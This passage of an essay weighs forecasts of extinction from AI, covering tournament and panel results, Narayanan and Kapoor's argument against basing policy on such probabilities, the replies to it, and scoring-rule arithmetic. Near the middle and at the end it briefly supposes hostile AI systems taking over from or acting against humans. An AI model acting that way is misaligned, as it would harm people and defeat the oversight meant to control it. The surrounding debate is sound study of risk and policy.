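| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

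On a cautious reading, the four results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about three to one. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

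Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such methods do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and it did not beat the trend method. The participants had still learned or known something useful, since the educated members of the public whom FRI tested scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

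A comparison that Karger described in 2024 helps explain why short-run accuracy didn't correlate with views on long-run risk. FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were very similar. If the two groups expect nearly the same things by 2025, the results can't show which of them understands AI better. The questions that resolve in 2030 may separate participants more. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

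### What faster progress would do to the extinction forecast

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the risk, and a survey after the tournament helps estimate by how much. FRI asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for AI extinction in the tournament. The tournament median for all superforecasters was higher, at 0.38%. The AI experts who answered gave a median of 2% in the tournament and 6% in the survey.

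Let q be the chance of AGI by 2070. The overall risk is then

P(extinction) = q × P(extinction if AGI) + (1 − q) × P(extinction if no AGI)

The superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. If AI poses almost no risk of extinction without AGI, these figures imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. If the results since 2022 persuaded the superforecasters to raise that chance to 60% and change nothing else, their forecast of AI extinction would nearly triple to 0.6%. If they became certain of AGI by 2070, it would be 1%.

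This is only an illustration, because medians do not combine the way one person's probabilities do. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of AGI at 20%, 60% and 90%, and the risk if it arrives at 1%, 0.1% and 4%. Their overall forecasts would be 0.2%, 0.06% and 3.6%, with a median of 0.2%. Multiplying the median chance of AGI by the median risk gives 0.6%, three times the true median. In the real data, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, which is hard to reconcile with a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, although the two questions defined the technology differently. The follow-up survey also asked about extinction from any cause, without defining extinction.

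The calculation suggests that faster progress alone could raise the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of about 4.4 at most, to 1%. Experts who make the same assumption about AGI put the risk at 6%. To close the rest of the gap, superforecasters would have to change their minds about what AGI would do, which they might if it arrived decades earlier than they expected.

### The 2026 forecasts

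The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, a different group of experts, has since produced newer forecasts of both AGI and catastrophe. For the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and gave a 75% chance of it by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives the chance of about 60% by 2065 used in the example above. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did.

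Even these forecasts may have underestimated AI progress. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

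Participants in the ninth wave, in May and June, forecast the risk of AI catastrophe, with the same threshold as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
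| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not comparable to the 3% for extinction, since a catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive. The closest match from 2022 is the AI experts' 12% for catastrophe, which did not depend on any scenario. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gives the experts' average weights as 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is roughly 4% to 8%, which would be lower than in 2022. However, those weights are the disputed vote shares, and the calculation again combines medians. The new panel may also simply contain fewer people who work on existential risk.

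In FRI's summary of the ninth wave, superforecasters give a median 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts. Superforecasters are therefore no longer the more sceptical group on every question about harm from AI. The summary gives no superforecaster median for catastrophe, a much larger event, and it is still unclear whether their estimates of catastrophe or extinction have risen along with their expectations of progress.

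## Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers in policy, and the replies

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor compare extinction forecasts with odds on the Kentucky Derby. They argue that a tipster doesn't have to justify the odds, because anyone can ignore them, but a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly must justify the ban to the people it harms. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these is available for AI extinction.

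Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI is very poor, though they accept that it could improve. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Tetlock has argued that even seemingly unique political events belong to some reference class. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning for politics. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people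 as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A reader commenting on the essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, proposed comparing the arrival of AI to meetings between peoples with very different technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That comparison suggests a much higher risk than the industrial revolution does. Nothing in the historical record shows which comparison is the better guide, so the suggestion tends to support Narayanan and Kapoor.

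A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge asteroid will strike. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

Without physics of this kind, even plentiful data don't extend far enough to give a reliable estimate of extinction risk. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers found that the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years follow a regular statistical curve. Extending the curve to a death toll of the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next 50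 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

For AI, forecasters have no such curve, so some break the problem into steps and multiply the probabilities. Another reader of the essay gave a 95% chance that AGI arrives, 65% that developers build powerful AI agents before making them safe becomes easy, 20% that safety efforts then fail, 50% that hostile AI could take over and 15% that no friendly AI would prevent it. The product is about 1%. Changing the last three figures to 30%, 60% and 30%, which would be just as easy to defend, gives 3.3%. The reader then cut the estimate a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000, for general reasons unrelated to the calculation, such as a distrust of anything that resembles an apocalyptic cult.

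### Whether a guess should be a number

The only remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of this kind "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants gave in the XPT and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

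Several critics replied that a probability needs no better basis than this. Liron Shapira discussed the essay in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. He attributed its argument to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in. Scott Alexander had already made a fuller case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that a probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it, but says that anyone who wants to know can ask. He argues that someone who knew nothing about AI would have to put the chance that it destroys the world at 50%, and that people find this absurd because they do know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

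Narayanan and Kapoor cite Alexander's post and say they largely agree with it. Their argument is about what a government may do with a figure that has little evidence behind it. A minister who takes Alexander's advice and asks about the evidence will find that it is weak, so the Bayesian objection does little to undermine their argument about policy.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, argues that people who avoid numbers make forecasts anyway, in vaguer language. She had worked for FRI and co-wrote its report on the XPT, so she was partly defending her own work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret very differently. They come close to giving a number once, when discussing Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%. They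 write that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put their own threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

Hickman also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers printed contradictory opinions. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have many precedents and this question closed quickly, so Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of this kind.

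In another of her examples, one person puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day might move the first to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%. The first person's figures are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Writing beliefs as numbers makes such a mistake easy to find, which supports Hickman's case. The mistake also shows that people who work with probabilities every day can make mistakes when the numbers are very small.

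Ezra Karger of FRI makes a more modest claim, that published forecasts let people say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. In his 2024 interview, he said that people at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without giving a figure. But he conceded that a policymaker would struggle to rely on a number from strangers recruited online, and would more easily trust analysts who explain how the danger might arise. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view. They praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning, and advise policymakers to ignore surveys that report only averages.

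### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to believe a forecaster who can't explain a figure. They say nobody would believe an accurate election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also argue mathematically that scoring forecasts cannot expose someone who exaggerates very small risks.

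They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, so it reports 1% for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer separate sets of questions. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

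To see why, let ε be G's floor of 1%. The two forecasters differ only on a fraction ε of the questions. On those, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule, so averaged over all questions it is of order ε² or ε³, respectively. Luck has a far larger effect, with a variance of roughly 0.1 per question. The average of N scores then has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N), which must be much smaller than F's advantage for that advantage to be detectable. So N must be of order 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier rule.

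These totals are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, which lets one of them draw an unluckier set. In a tournament, forecasters usually answer many of the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores whenever the true probability was above 1%, and the luck on those questions would cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, but their other assumptions are enough to do so. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap between the two scores has a mean of about ε²/4 per question and a variance of about the same size. F has a 95% chance of leading once the mean gap is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which requires

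N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε²

or about 110,000 questions. If every question has a true probability below 1%, the number falls by another factor of 100. The first row of the table gives Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, and the others are new arithmetic on their assumptions.

| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | 100 million | 1 trillion |
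| The same set | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same set, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A simpler check needs even fewer events. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. The chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if 1% were right, and 99.97% if the true probabilities were one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

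The harder task is to find 300 independent events that resemble AI extinction. Coups, bank failures and large earthquakes could supply enough rare events, and forecasters who forecast those accurately would have shown skill with small probabilities. But that skill might not carry over to AI. This is the reference class problem again, and a better scoring rule would not solve it.

### Are the estimates too high?

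Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. They say that people who already believe in the risk are more likely to enter the field, that like-minded colleagues influence them once they are there, and that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They expect a similar bias among forecasters, because many of them belong to the effective altruism movement. In the XPT, far fewer superforecasters than experts had links to the movement, so it supports the claim about experts better than the claim about forecasters.

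They also argue that scoring rules inflate the forecasts. The logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily, they reason, that an unsure forecaster should answer near the top of his or her range. In a footnote, they say more precisely that a proper scoring rule rewards the mean of the range, while the median may be closer to what people think of as a belief. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the true risk is 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.7%. But the mean is the correct probability for that person to give, just as 1/3 was for Lohn's half-hidden die, so giving it is not an exaggeration. Scoring could also hardly have raised the XPT medians for 2100, because participants' own forecasts for that date earned no accuracy bonus.

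titotal describes another source of overestimates. A man who knows little about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because 99% certainty that it won't happen would seem arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. But titotal's list also includes errors in the other direction. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid information that would frighten them. Multiplying steps can mislead too. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as a series of hurdles with even odds at each, though a candidate who clears one is probably more likely to clear the next. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI disaster. For someone with no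 idea how well the layers will work, Grossi argues, disaster is likelier than it first appears. titotal concludes that extinction estimates are too uncertain to be informative, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on reliability but not on the direction of the error.

If policymakers must use one of the figures, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts', arguing that trained forecasters have generally beaten specialists. The XPT results so far weaken the case for that choice, since the two groups tied overall and the AI experts were more accurate on questions about AI.

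Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments, and that skill at predicting past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting future ones. The AI experts are now the better choice by that test, but it is unknown whether they are also better at forecasting extinction. Milestones also have to measure something important. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams. They would prefer forecasts of changes in employment or military spending.

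### Who has to justify what

An error in the estimate matters most when a government multiplies the probability by the harm. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Counting everyone who might ever be born makes the figure far larger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. FRI's survey of college graduates shows how unstable the calculation is. The graduates' first median estimate, 2%, implies 160 million expected deaths, and their second, 1 in 30 million, implies about 270.

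Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, people who want restrictions must therefore justify their estimates. For this reason, they set aside arguments that the risk might be higher than forecasters think.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk, and whether policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. The first question exposes an inconsistency, because a claim that restrictions raise the risk needs as much evidence as a claim that they lower it. This doesn't undermine the principle about freedom, which would put the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions even if the evidence were evenly balanced. Those advocates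 could reply, however, that developing AI without restrictions also imposes a danger on people who reasonably object to it.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. A 3% risk might justify a costly ban that reduced it to 1%, but not one that left it at 3%. The headline forecasts do not include estimates of a ban's effect.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, argues against waiting in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). In early March 2020, some people saw how fast Covid was spreading and expected a pandemic, while others doubted it because disasters are rare. The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of the second group's mistake of treating a very uncertain situation as if it were known to be safe. It admits that many other scares came to nothing, such as the one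 over Halley's Comet in 1910. The charge is somewhat unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare.

### Policies for a range of risks

Narayanan and Kapoor describe those preparations in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They class an AI takeover as a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the risk. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters can't agree on nuclear war either, since the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for one before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. The asteroid is also an odd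 choice, because the 2024 essay uses asteroids as its example of a well-founded estimate. Astronomers kept measuring YR4, so a risk can evidently be speculative in this sense and still deserve attention.

Because people will go on disagreeing about AI, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They recommend research funding, transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and calls Narayanan and Kapoor roughly 75% allies. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) also finds substantial agreement on near-term policy. A government can adopt measures like these without deciding whether the 0.38% or the 3% forecast of extinction is right.

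Other recommendations do depend on how likely superintelligence is. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release of models, more competition and several regulators instead of one, but accept that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Suppose such a policy brings a benefit B if AI stays controllable and does harm H if it does not, and let p be the chance that it does not. On an expected-value calculation, the policy is worth adopting only if

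(1 − p)B > pH, which means p < B/(B + H)

If a policy's potential harm is a hundred times its benefit, the policy is worth adopting only if the probability of that harm is below about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding, partly because nobody can measure the benefit or the harm either. But a government that adopts the policy is still betting that the risk is low enough to justify it.

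In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor left somewhat more room for restrictions. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had asked whether AI is a normal technology and concluded that its dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a policy is extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification must be. They regard export controls on chips as modest and concede that limiting access to advanced models might help for a short time. But because openly available models are only months behind the best, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into defences, such as security testing for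 hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Those defences target people who misuse AI. The AI Futures Project argues that defence fails if the defenders' AI systems, as well as the attackers', are hostile to humans.
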